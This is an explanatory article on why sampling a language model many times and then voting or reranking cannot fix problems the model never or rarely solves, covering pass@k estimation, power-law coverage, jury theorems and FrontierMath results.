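# Why voting and reranking many sampled answers does not solve problems a language model cannot solve

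## What is parallel sampling, and what does "cannot solve" mean?

Parallel sampling means running a language model many times on the same problem and returning one of the results, to get a better answer without changing the model. Researchers also call it repeated sampling or resampling, and count it as a form of test-time compute, the computation spent using a model rather than training it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) described an influential early version in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They drew 40 answers to each question and returned the most common one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 per question.

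Parallel sampling raises accuracy, sometimes by a lot, on problems that the model gets right some of the time. It hardly helps when right answers never appear or appear too rarely to find. When one wrong answer is more common than the right one, voting can be less accurate than taking a single sample. People describe all of these as problems the model "cannot solve", but they need different remedies.

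### Where the attempts come from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the software picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So for any given problem, the model defines a probability distribution over every reply it could write. An attempt, or sample, is one complete solution drawn at random from that distribution, independently of the others.

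A setting called temperature controls how much the attempts differ. The software divides each token's score by the temperature T before converting it to a probability, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T) (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025, *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*). If two tokens' scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring one is about 7 times as likely as the other at T = 1, 55 times as likely at T = 0.5, and less than 3 times as likely at T = 2. At T = 0 the top-scoring token always wins, so every run produces the same text and repeated runs are no help. A solution may be thousands of tokens long, and one unlikely token near the start can lead to a completely different approach.

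On reasoning problems, the model usually writes out its intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving the answer. Two chains almost never match word for word, so a program has to extract their final answers to compare them. Wang and colleagues took whatever followed the words "The answer is". One of their examples asks how much a woman earns by selling the eggs left over after breakfast and baking. One chain might subtract the eggs eaten and then the eggs used for baking, while another might add those two numbers first and subtract the total. Both end in 18 dollars, so they count as the same answer. The probability of a final answer is then the total probability of all the chains that lead to it. Proofs and computer programs have no short final answer to extract, so the attempt as a whole is right or wrong.

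The success rate, p, is the probability that one attempt by a given model at a given problem is correct. It also depends on the prompt, the tools available, the permitted length and the temperature. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how p varies with temperature for four models, typically with 1,500 attempts per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. At temperature zero, p can only be 0 or 1, since every attempt is the same. At very high temperatures, the text degenerates and p is close to 0. In between, p had a single peak for almost every problem. Some problems that a model got wrong at temperature zero had quite a high success rate just above it, because a little randomness was enough to steer the model away from the wrong solution.

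Orly and colleagues also convert p into a "hardness", −1/ln(1 − p), which is the number of attempts that gives a 63% chance of at least one success. A 10% success rate means about 9 or 10 attempts, and a 0.1% success rate means about 1,000.

This arithmetic assumes that p is the same for every attempt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this assumption on records of a small Llama model, with 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems in each of five sessions. Each problem's success rate varied between sessions barely more than chance would produce. The 256th attempt is therefore as likely to succeed as the first, and the 255 attempts before it do not affect its odds.

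### Parallel and sequential compute

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, describe methods as parallel if they draw several candidates and keep one, and as sequential if the model criticises an earlier answer and then revises it. A single longer chain of thought is also sequential, because every step can use the steps before it. A survey, *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), strictly defines parallel methods as those in which all the paths start at the beginning, run without further branching, and come together only at the end.

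In practice, parallel and sequential compute are combined. In Brown and colleagues' software experiments, each attempt was an entire session in which the model looked through and edited a code repository. Yang and colleagues allowed up to 131,072 tokens for a single mathematics answer. Ten attempts of that length contain a great deal of sequential compute, and only the choice among them is parallel.

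Parallel sampling also depends on being able to discard failed attempts. This is possible with a mathematics answer, but not when an agent has already changed someone's files. For tasks like the agent's, Yang and colleagues had the model draft several plans and carry out only one.

### Finding a right answer and choosing it

After sampling, a selection method picks one of the attempts. Self-consistency, or majority voting, returns the most common final answer, even if it has less than half of the votes. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) returns the candidate with the highest average similarity to the other samples, so it works for translations and other texts that rarely match exactly. Best-of-N returns whichever of N attempts a verifier scores highest. The verifier is often a reward model, a model trained to give attempts a numerical score. An automatic check, such as a proof checker or a suite of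 software tests, accepts or rejects each attempt individually.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes between the last two, ranking and verification. Ranking always selects an answer, even when every attempt is wrong, but verification can reject them all so that sampling can continue. Only some checks are sound, meaning that they never accept a wrong answer. A proof checker is sound, but a set of software tests may accept a false positive, a program with a bug that no test covers.

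Suppose the right answer to a problem is 84, and ten attempts end in 72, 84, 72, 60, 84, 72, 90, 72, 84 and 81. Three attempts are right, but a vote returns 72, which appears four times. A sound check returns 84. A reward model returns 84 only if one of the three correct attempts gets the top score. If the four 72s were instead four different wrong answers, the vote would return 84, even though only three attempts would still be correct. Whether voting works therefore depends on how the errors are spread as well as on p.

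In both versions the problem counts towards coverage, also written pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Selection means choosing one answer to return without knowing which attempts are correct. Yang and colleagues express final accuracy as coverage times conversion, where conversion is the share of covered problems for which the selection rule returns a correct candidate. If coverage is 80% and conversion is 50%, the user gets a correct answer 40% of the time.

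Extra attempts can never lower coverage, but they are not guaranteed to leave selection unharmed. Coverage figures need careful interpretation because computing them requires an answer key or a sound check, and someone with an unsolved problem has no answer key.

### Three ways of failing

When a system returns a wrong answer after a model has made many attempts at a problem, one possible reason is that p is zero. An exact zero is unusual, because softmax gives every token some probability. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every sequence a non-zero probability would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples. But exact zeros do occur at temperature zero, and they can occur when the software discards all but the most likely tokens, as Wang and colleagues did for three of their four models by keeping only the top 40. They also occur when a solution needs more text than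 the limit allows, or a fact that the model cannot look up. Bay and Yearick describe such problems as a "hard core" that no amount of sampling can solve. Better selection doesn't help either, because there is no correct answer to select. Solving these problems requires changing what an attempt can contain, through further training, a different model, a tool, the missing information, or a longer piece of work that builds on partial results.

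It may also be that p is above zero but too small for any affordable number of attempts. At ten cents an attempt, a correct solution costs about $100 on average if p is one in a thousand, and about $100,000 if p is one in a million. $100 is a low price for a new theorem but far too much for a homework answer, so whether p is too small depends partly on the budget. The remedy is to raise p or make attempts cheaper. Either way, the system also needs a check that can pick one right attempt out of thousands of wrong ones.

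Experiments have trouble distinguishing a tiny p from a p of zero. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes an attempt to do so on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 had failed ten randomly chosen problems in all of 32 runs, and 100 more runs on each produced no success. A footnote explains why these failures don't show that p is zero. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half of the time, p is 1 in 1,024, and the model needs 709 attempts to have an even chance of one success. A test with 132 attempts would miss such a problem 88% of the time. As a rule of thumb, n failures in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 3/n.

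The same caution applies to a result Wu and colleagues report for a school competition problem that requires counting the zeros of sin(7π sin 5x). A small model, Qwen3-4B, solved it in 2 of 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and in none of 1,024 at temperature 0.9. Wu and colleagues conclude that the problem is solvable at one temperature and not at the other. They may be right, and they report that none of the attempts at 0.9 used the reasoning that had worked at 0.7. But if p had been 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, there would still have been no correct answers at 0.9 about one time in seven.

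A very small success rate can also come from lucky guesses. Answers in that competition, the AIME, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right about once in a thousand tries. When Wu and colleagues raised the number of attempts to 13,312, they got correct final answers on problems that had gone unsolved before. They then used GPT-5 to compare the reasoning with human solutions, and it classified the reasoning in these cases as invalid. Lucky guesses are less likely on FrontierMath, since its answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions.

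In the remaining case, as in the example of the ten attempts, right answers do appear but a wrong answer is more common. Here p can be 30% or even 45%. Such a problem can be solved with a sound way to check answers, but a system that votes will fail on it, and will fail more reliably with more votes. The remedy is to choose answers by something other than frequency, or to change the model or the prompt so that the common error becomes less common.

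A problem can have both of the last two difficulties. If p is one in a thousand, some wrong answer is almost certainly more frequent than the right one, so drawing more samples does not help without a way to check them. A sound check makes the right answer easy to choose once it has been sampled, but finding it still takes many samples.

A model can also appear unable to solve a problem because the test is faulty. In its 2025 piece, Epoch AI assumed, as a conservative figure, that 10% of the FrontierMath problems had errors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some of these errors may not have caused correct answers to be marked wrong, but some problems that looked out of reach may have had a wrong answer key.

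### Hard for which model?

Each of these conditions depends on the model as well as the problem. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) sorted competition mathematics problems into five difficulty levels by the studied model's success rate, estimated from 2,048 attempts per problem. These levels were better than human-assigned difficulty labels at predicting how much extra test-time compute would help.

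A new model can also routinely solve problems that earlier models almost never solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%) in a single run on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 83.0% for the later GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7 between these tests, but those changes cannot account for most of the rise.

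## How often does at least one of many attempts succeed?

If a model solves a problem with probability p, one attempt fails with probability 1 − p. The attempts are independent, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The average of this quantity over a benchmark's problems is the expected coverage with k attempts per problem. The table gives rounded values for four problems and for a benchmark made up of those four.

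| Success rate p | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the four | 7.8% | 26.7% | 41.1% | 52.4% | 65.8% |

If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is close to p times k when k is much smaller than 1/p, so ten times as many attempts give almost ten times the chance. The chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with k, to about 37% at k = 1/p and 5% at k = 3/p. A 95% chance of at least one success takes 9 attempts at p = 0.3, 299 at p = 0.01 and about 30,000 at p = 0.0001.

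Each solvable problem goes from almost certainly unsolved to almost certainly solved over a fairly short range of k, but these ranges are far apart, so the average rises gradually, by 11 to 19 points for every tenfold increase in attempts. It can never pass 75%, because no number of attempts solves the fourth problem.

### Estimating coverage from real attempts

In practice p is unknown, so researchers sample n attempts at a problem and count the c correct ones. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives too low a figure on average. For example, if p = 0.5, the true chance of at least one success in two attempts is 75%. If researchers sample two attempts, they see no successes a quarter of the time and estimate 0%, one success half the time and estimate 75%, and two successes a quarter of the time and estimate 100%. The average estimate is 62.5%. The errors don't cancel because underestimating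 p lowers the result more than overestimating p by the same amount raises it.

The standard remedy comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model. Its estimate for one problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts, taken from the n, that contain only failures. In the example with two attempts, this gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which averages the correct 75%. If three of ten attempts are right, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no right answer, so the estimate for five attempts is 91.7%. The obvious method gives 83.2%. Averaging the estimates over all problems gives the benchmark's pass@k.

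The formula works only when k is no larger than n. With ten sampled answers per problem, it can give an unbiased estimate of coverage at ten attempts, but not at a hundred.

### Why a benchmark's coverage rises slowly

On many benchmarks, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly as a power law, in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b. This is far slower than exponential decline, because each halving requires multiplying the total number of attempts by a constant factor rather than adding a constant number. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, asked how the average could fall so slowly when the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially.

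They attribute this to how p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, varies across problems. After k attempts, a model has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k but not those with p well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of the benchmark with p below 1/k. Making ten times as many attempts divides that threshold by ten, and the gain depends on how many problems have p between the new threshold and the old one.

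Suppose the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), say C·p^(b−1). The unsolved share is the integral of (1 − p)^k times this density. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation that substitutes z = pk. For large k, the factor (1 − z/k)^k approaches e^(−z), and the integral comes to C·Γ(b)·k^(−b), where Γ(b) is a constant. So a power law in the spread of difficulty produces a power law in coverage. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: coverage follows such a power law only if the density of p has this form near zero. (Their theorems use the negative logarithm of coverage, which is almost equal to the unsolved share once coverage is high.)

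A common model for the spread of p is the Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Under this model, the unsolved share falls in proportion to k^(−α) for large k. If all values of p are equally likely (α = β = 1), the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is 50% after one attempt, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. With a smaller α, more problems have p near zero. Bay and Yearick calculate that halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is 2 times as many when α is 1, 4 times when α is 0.5, and 32 times when α is 0.2.

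Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on two sets of records. In one, small research models called Pythia attempted 128 competition mathematics problems from a set called MATH. In the other, attackers tried to jailbreak commercial and open models into complying with 159 harmful requests. The curve for each individual problem or request was exponential, as it nearly has to be if attempts are independent. The spread of success rates was more informative. It had the predicted tail near zero, and for the Pythia models the exponents implied by the tails agreed closely with those of the coverage curves. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no such tail, because the attackers eventually succeeded on every request, and its curve rose faster than a power law.

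Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that such tails are common because benchmark designers deliberately include problems of varying difficulty, and because researchers pay more attention to striking patterns. If so, the power law depends on the choice of problems as well as the model, and a new benchmark may not follow it.

Under a pure power law, coverage approaches 100% as k grows. If a share π₀ of the problems has p = 0, coverage instead approaches 1 − π₀, as Bay and Yearick prove. A flattening curve suggests such a ceiling but does not establish it, because problems with a p of one in a million flatten the curve in the same way until k reaches the hundreds of thousands.

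### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Brown and colleagues published the best-known measurements in 2024. They tested models on five tasks: GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems; MATH; MiniF2F-MATH, in which the model writes proofs for the Lean proof checker; CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems; and SWE-bench Lite, in which the model fixes reported bugs in real software. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct made 10,000 attempts at each problem in the first four tasks, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite.

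Coverage rose on all five. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system of the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%. Given enough attempts, the Llama and DeepSeek models also passed GPT-4o's single-attempt score on every task tested. Making several attempts with a cheaper model could also save money. Five attempts per problem with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite problems for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

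Some of the steepest rises came from very weak models. Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, and Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests. But none of the eight Pythia models solved a single CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much stronger model, also left many CodeContests problems unsolved. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) counted, from the published records, 87 of 140 problems that it failed in all 10,000 attempts. Its coverage was about 16% at 16 attempts, 29% at 1,000 and 38% at 10,000. Coverage was still rising, so some of the 87 problems probably had a small p rather than a p of zero. For each of them, 10,000 failures in a row put p below about 0.03%, with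 95% confidence.

Coverage also rose with more attempts on MATH. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average of 27% of the 128 problems with a single attempt. Its coverage was 82.9% at 100 attempts, about 93% at 1,000 and 98.44% at 10,000, which left two problems unsolved.

Brown and colleagues also tried to choose an answer without the answer key, by majority voting, by best-of-N with a reward model, and by a vote weighted with the reward model's scores. Increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 improved the accuracy of these methods by at most 0.91 percentage points, from 40.50% to 41.41%. The additional 9,900 attempts per problem produced at least one correct answer for about 20 more problems, but only about one more correct final answer. Voting gained little because a rare correct answer does not change which answer is most common.

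When answers can be checked automatically, as proofs and programs can, higher coverage means more solved problems, provided the check is reliable. In these experiments, 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had unreliable tests, which could pass a program on one run and fail it on another. Leaving out these problems gave similar results.

### Sound reasoning or lucky guesses?

On GSM8K and MATH, an attempt counts as correct if its final answer matches the key, regardless of the reasoning. To see how often the reasoning was sound, Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's chains of thought on GSM8K problems where the final answer matched the key.

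| Success rate on the problem | Chains read | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning | Wrong answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75–100% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 10–25% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 0–10% | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |

They judged 96 of the 105 chains sound, or 91%. The three chains in the last column all came from one problem with an incorrect answer key. The 8B model sometimes gave the key's incorrect answer and so got credit for solving the problem. The stronger 70B model never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only GSM8K problem it was counted as failing to solve.

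This is good evidence that successes on GSM8K are mostly real, but it doesn't extend to the rarest ones. Only five of the 128 problems had a success rate of 10% or less, and the gains on MATH beyond 100 attempts come mainly from problems with a p below 1%. Sound solutions to those problems are so rare that many of the successes may be lucky guesses, like those Wu and colleagues found on the AIME. If one attempt in a thousand is a lucky guess, 100 attempts have a 9.5% chance of including one, and 10,000 attempts almost always include one. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, which a guess would match more often than one time in a thousand. Guessing could plausibly explain much of Pythia-160M's 57%, given that its average success rate was 0.27%.

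Guessing matters much less for proofs and programs. A Lean proof that the model finds by luck is still valid, and Gemma-2B could not have reached 7.1% on CodeContests by guessing a number. The very high coverage figures are therefore more trustworthy on tasks where the whole attempt has to work than on tests with short answers.

### Predicting coverage from fewer attempts

Drawing 10,000 attempts at every problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to predict coverage at large k from a small number of attempts. The same methods could help developers estimate how often rare harmful behaviour occurs, since a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations will happen often in a product with millions of users.

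The simplest way to predict coverage at large k is to measure it at small k and extend the trend as a straight line on logarithmic axes. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, list several faults in this method. The points on the line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The curve may not be a power law at all. Even if it is, the trend at small k may come from a part of the curve that fades out as k grows. In their tests, the straight line often predicted coverage above 100%.

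Schaeffer and colleagues had instead fitted a distribution to the success rates and calculated coverage from that. On artificial data with a known exponent, this cut the relative error in the exponent about tenfold compared with the straight line. But their fitting procedure binned the success rates in a way that put too much weight near zero. Kazdan and colleagues, who include Schaeffer, found that the procedure consistently underestimated coverage at large k.

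Their replacement fits a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem. Coverage at large k depends almost entirely on the hardest problems, and it hardly matters whether an easy one has a p of 0.25 or 0.75, so the method gives each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far. It breaks ties by choosing the problem with the fewest attempts. They predicted coverage at up to 1,000 attempts from budgets of roughly one to a hundred attempts per problem, and compared the predictions with records of 10,000 attempts per problem. Their predictions were the most accurate on CodeContests, MATH and a set of harmful requests.

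The method cannot detect a ceiling on coverage, though, because a Beta distribution gives no weight to p = 0 exactly. The method therefore assumes, whatever the data, that every problem has some chance of being solved, and its predicted coverage always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows.

Singh and Singh prove more generally that n attempts per problem do not always determine coverage beyond n attempts, however many problems the benchmark has. Suppose a model attempts each problem once and half of the attempts succeed. Every problem could have p = 0.5, or half of the problems could have p = 1 and the rest p = 0. The results look the same in both cases, but coverage at ten attempts is 99.9% in the first and 50% in the second. A second attempt at each problem would distinguish these two cases, but not every pair of cases with the same average p. From n attempts per problem, we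 can estimate the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ, but coverage at k attempts also depends on the averages of the higher powers up to p^k.

Singh and Singh calculated how precisely 16 attempts per problem could determine the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts, assuming unlimited problems of the same kind. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, the share could be anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6%. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrowed to between 3.08% and 3.19%, and the full records gave 3.14%. Beta forecasts from 64 attempts per problem were too pessimistic on MATH and far too optimistic for the 70B model on GSM8K. On GSM8K, a single problem with 13 successes in 10,000 attempts accounted for nearly all the remaining failures, while every other problem had a chance of success above 0.2 per attempt. A smooth Beta curve fitted to the easy problems could not account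 for this one exception.

Predictions from a few attempts are useful, but they depend on an assumption about problems the model has not yet solved. Singh and Singh recommend drawing at least k attempts per problem to report pass@k, and presenting estimates for any k larger than the number of attempts as forecasts.

### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath

Earlier work suggested that coverage, the share of problems solved in at least one run, grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of runs. If that continued without limit, existing models would eventually solve everything. In October 2025, Epoch AI tested this on FrontierMath with 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark. It also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web.

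| Runs | GPT-5, solved at least once | ChatGPT Agent, solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not run |

For GPT-5, successive doublings of the number of runs added 5.4, 4.5, 3.3, 2.1 and 1.5 percentage points. Each gain was about a point smaller than the one before, so Epoch AI projected a gain of half a point at 64 runs and none after that. It guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50%, but noted that very slow growth without limit was also possible.

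The curve flattened faster than a power law. Under a power law, each doubling of the number of runs would remove the same proportion of the unsolved problems. The counts of unsolved problems were about 205, 189, 176, 167, 160 and 156, so the proportion removed fell from 8% at the first doubling to 2.5% at the last. One would expect this if many of the remaining problems had a p at or near zero, but 32 runs are too few to distinguish zero from near zero.

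Epoch AI therefore ran each of ten unsolved problems 100 more times, and every run failed. For a single problem, 132 failures in a row put p below about 2.2% at 95% confidence (the 3/n rule gives 2.3%). The 100 new runs are fairer evidence, because Epoch AI chose the problems for having failed in the earlier runs, and the new runs alone give a limit of 3.0%. Both limits still allow a p well above zero, and both easily allow the 1 in 1,024 of Epoch AI's ten-step problem.

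The test is also limited by its sample of ten problems, which Epoch AI drew from the 125 that no model had solved in any run. If a quarter of those 125 had been solvable within 100 more runs, a random sample of ten would still have included none of them about one time in twenty. The result therefore rules out the idea that most of the unsolved problems were solvable within another 100 runs, as Epoch AI concluded, but about 30 of them could have been.

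Epoch AI then pooled all the runs it had, including 52 runs of various models from its own records and 20 of OpenAI's o4-mini. Together, the runs had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%, at least once. The models' abilities overlapped heavily. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other system had solved, while ChatGPT Agent's 16 runs solved 14, probably because it could search the web. Epoch AI added 7 percentage points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and another 6 for all the other models, to estimate an upper limit of 70% for the models of the day. It described the last steps as guesswork.

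The ten-step example also shows why such a limit may not last long. If the chance of getting each step right rises from 50% to 70%, the success rate on the whole problem rises from 0.1% to 2.8%. At 90% per step it is 35%, and at 95% it is 60%. An improvement that looks modest on any single step can therefore let a model routinely solve a problem that looked hopeless in 132 attempts.

### Did the ceiling hold?

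Since the 70% estimate, Epoch AI has found far more errors in the benchmark than it had expected, and newer models have done much better.

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, and in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. In a notice dated 11 May 2026 on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. After a human review, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed five in its June revision, together about 43% of the total.

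If the answer key is wrong, a model can solve the problem correctly and still have a measured success rate of zero. If errors were as common among the ten problems Epoch AI retried as in the rest of the benchmark, about four of the ten had one. By October 2025, 43% of the problems had not been solved by any model, which happens to be about the same as the share with errors. The two groups need not be the same, since some errors may have been in problems that models were already solving, and some correct problems were very hard. But according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores across the board while leaving the ranking of the models broadly similar. Benchmark errors therefore accounted for part of the apparent limit on what models could solve.

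Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, so the cleanest evidence about the models comes from newer models' scores on the old version. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had, and 42% of the 53 whose solutions it did not have. In that one run, it solved about half of all 290 problems. One run of the newer model did as well as Epoch AI had expected from any number of runs of GPT-5. This is consistent with the 70% estimate, because GPT-5.4 Pro could have reached 50% just by being more reliable on the 57% of problems that some model had already solved.

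Tier 4 gives a stronger test of whether models have gone on to solve new problems. Ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 18 of the 48 problems (38%) in the old version. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, which corresponds to 40 of its 41 private problems. Epoch AI had corrected at most 12 of those 41, so at least 29 were unchanged, and GPT-6 Astra solved at least 28 of the unchanged ones because it missed only one problem overall. GPT-5.4 had solved at most 18 of those 28, so GPT-6 Astra solved at least ten unchanged problems that GPT-5.4 did not solve in any of its ten runs.

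Other developers' models improved quickly too. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026. Claude Fable 5 reached 87.8% on the corrected version. These results show that language models in general can go well beyond the 2025 ceiling. They are also consistent with the narrower claim that further runs of GPT-5 would have solved few additional problems, since the later gains came from different models.

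Very low success rates now occur on harder problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, collects 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and requires models to prove or disprove them in Lean, so a guessed answer gets no credit. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%).

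## Why does voting fix some problems and worsen others?

More attempts can only raise coverage, but they can make a vote either more or less accurate. The simplest case is a vote between two answers. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a jury that decides by majority, where each member is independently right with the same probability p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form of his theorem, which covers only juries of odd size to avoid ties. If p is above one half, the chance of a correct majority grows with the size of the jury and approaches certainty. If p is below one half, the chance shrinks towards zero.

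If each sampled answer independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote over three answers is right 64.8% of the time, over 11 about 75%, and over 101 about 98%. If the chance is 40%, the figures are 35.2%, about 25% and about 2%.

To see why one half is the dividing line, suppose that 2m − 1 jurors have voted and two more arrive. The newcomers can change the result only if the margin is a single vote. They rescue a wrong verdict if m − 1 of the earlier votes were right and both newcomers are right. They spoil a correct verdict if m of the earlier votes were right and both newcomers are wrong. The chance of a rescue minus the chance of a spoiled verdict is

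C(2m − 1, m) · [p(1 − p)]^m · (2p − 1).

Only the last factor can be negative, which happens exactly when p is below one half. Going from one vote to three raises accuracy by 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048 at p = 0.6 and lowers it by the same amount at p = 0.4.

The same arithmetic applies when a language model answers a yes-or-no question several times. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B judged nine times whether a piece of work met each item in a marking scheme. On about a fifth of the items, fewer than half of its nine judgements were right. For those items, a single judgement was right 10.5% of the time, a vote of three 6.5% and a vote of five 4.4%. A vote of all nine was never right, but only because the group was defined as the items that most of the nine judgements got wrong.

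### More than two possible answers

Most problems have many possible wrong answers, so the right one can win a vote with less than half of the probability. It only has to be the mode, the final answer the model is most likely to give on that problem. With enough attempts, the vote almost always returns the mode, whether or not it is correct.

The proof compares the mode with one rival at a time. Each attempt scores +1 if it gives the mode, −1 if it gives the rival, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the mode's lead over the rival as a share of all votes. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches the difference between the two answers' probabilities, which is positive. So the chance that the rival gets at least as many votes as the mode shrinks to zero as the number of attempts grows.

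A reply has a limited length, so only finitely many answers can compete with the most likely one, the mode. The chance that at least one of them gets at least as many votes as the mode is no more than the sum of their separate chances, which shrinks to zero as the number of votes grows. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) shows that if there are A possible answers and the mode is more probable than the runner-up by γ, then K votes fail to return the mode with probability at most (A − 1)·e^(−Kγ²/2).

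As the number of votes grows, accuracy on a single problem therefore tends to 1 if the model's most probable answer is right and to 0 if it is wrong. The only exception is an exact tie for the highest probability, in which case the winner among the tied answers is random however many votes there are.

Voting over many samples can push accuracy toward 1 on one problem and toward 0 on another, even when both have the same success rate, p = 0.3. In the first problem, the errors are spread over 14 wrong answers with probability 0.05 each. In the second, one wrong answer has probability 0.45 and five others have probability 0.05 each. The table assumes that ties are broken at random.

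| Attempts | At least one right, either problem | Vote right, scattered errors | Vote right, one common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 48% | 31% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | over 90% | 19% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 4% |
| Limit | 100% | 100% | 0% |

When errors are scattered, the right answer is six times as common as any rival, so a few votes are usually enough to select it. With one common error, five votes are slightly more accurate than one, because even a few votes tend to eliminate the rare answers. After that, more votes make the common error more certain to win, because its probability is 0.45 and the right answer's is 0.3.

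Working out how well a vote would do therefore requires knowing which attempts gave the same answer, as well as which were right. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) makes this point about evaluation logs. The success rate alone can be misleading. Bay and Yearick found that, across 500 competition problems, a small Llama model's success rate was above one half on only 20%, but its most common answer was right on 45%.

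### How many votes does it take?

The number of votes needed to reach the limit depends mainly on the gap between the top two answers. In *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025), Huang, Li and colleagues show that if the right answer leads by Δ, then 2·ln(1/δ)/Δ² votes are enough to keep the chance of error below δ. They also show that some problems need about 1/Δ² votes. Halving the lead therefore requires about four times as many votes.

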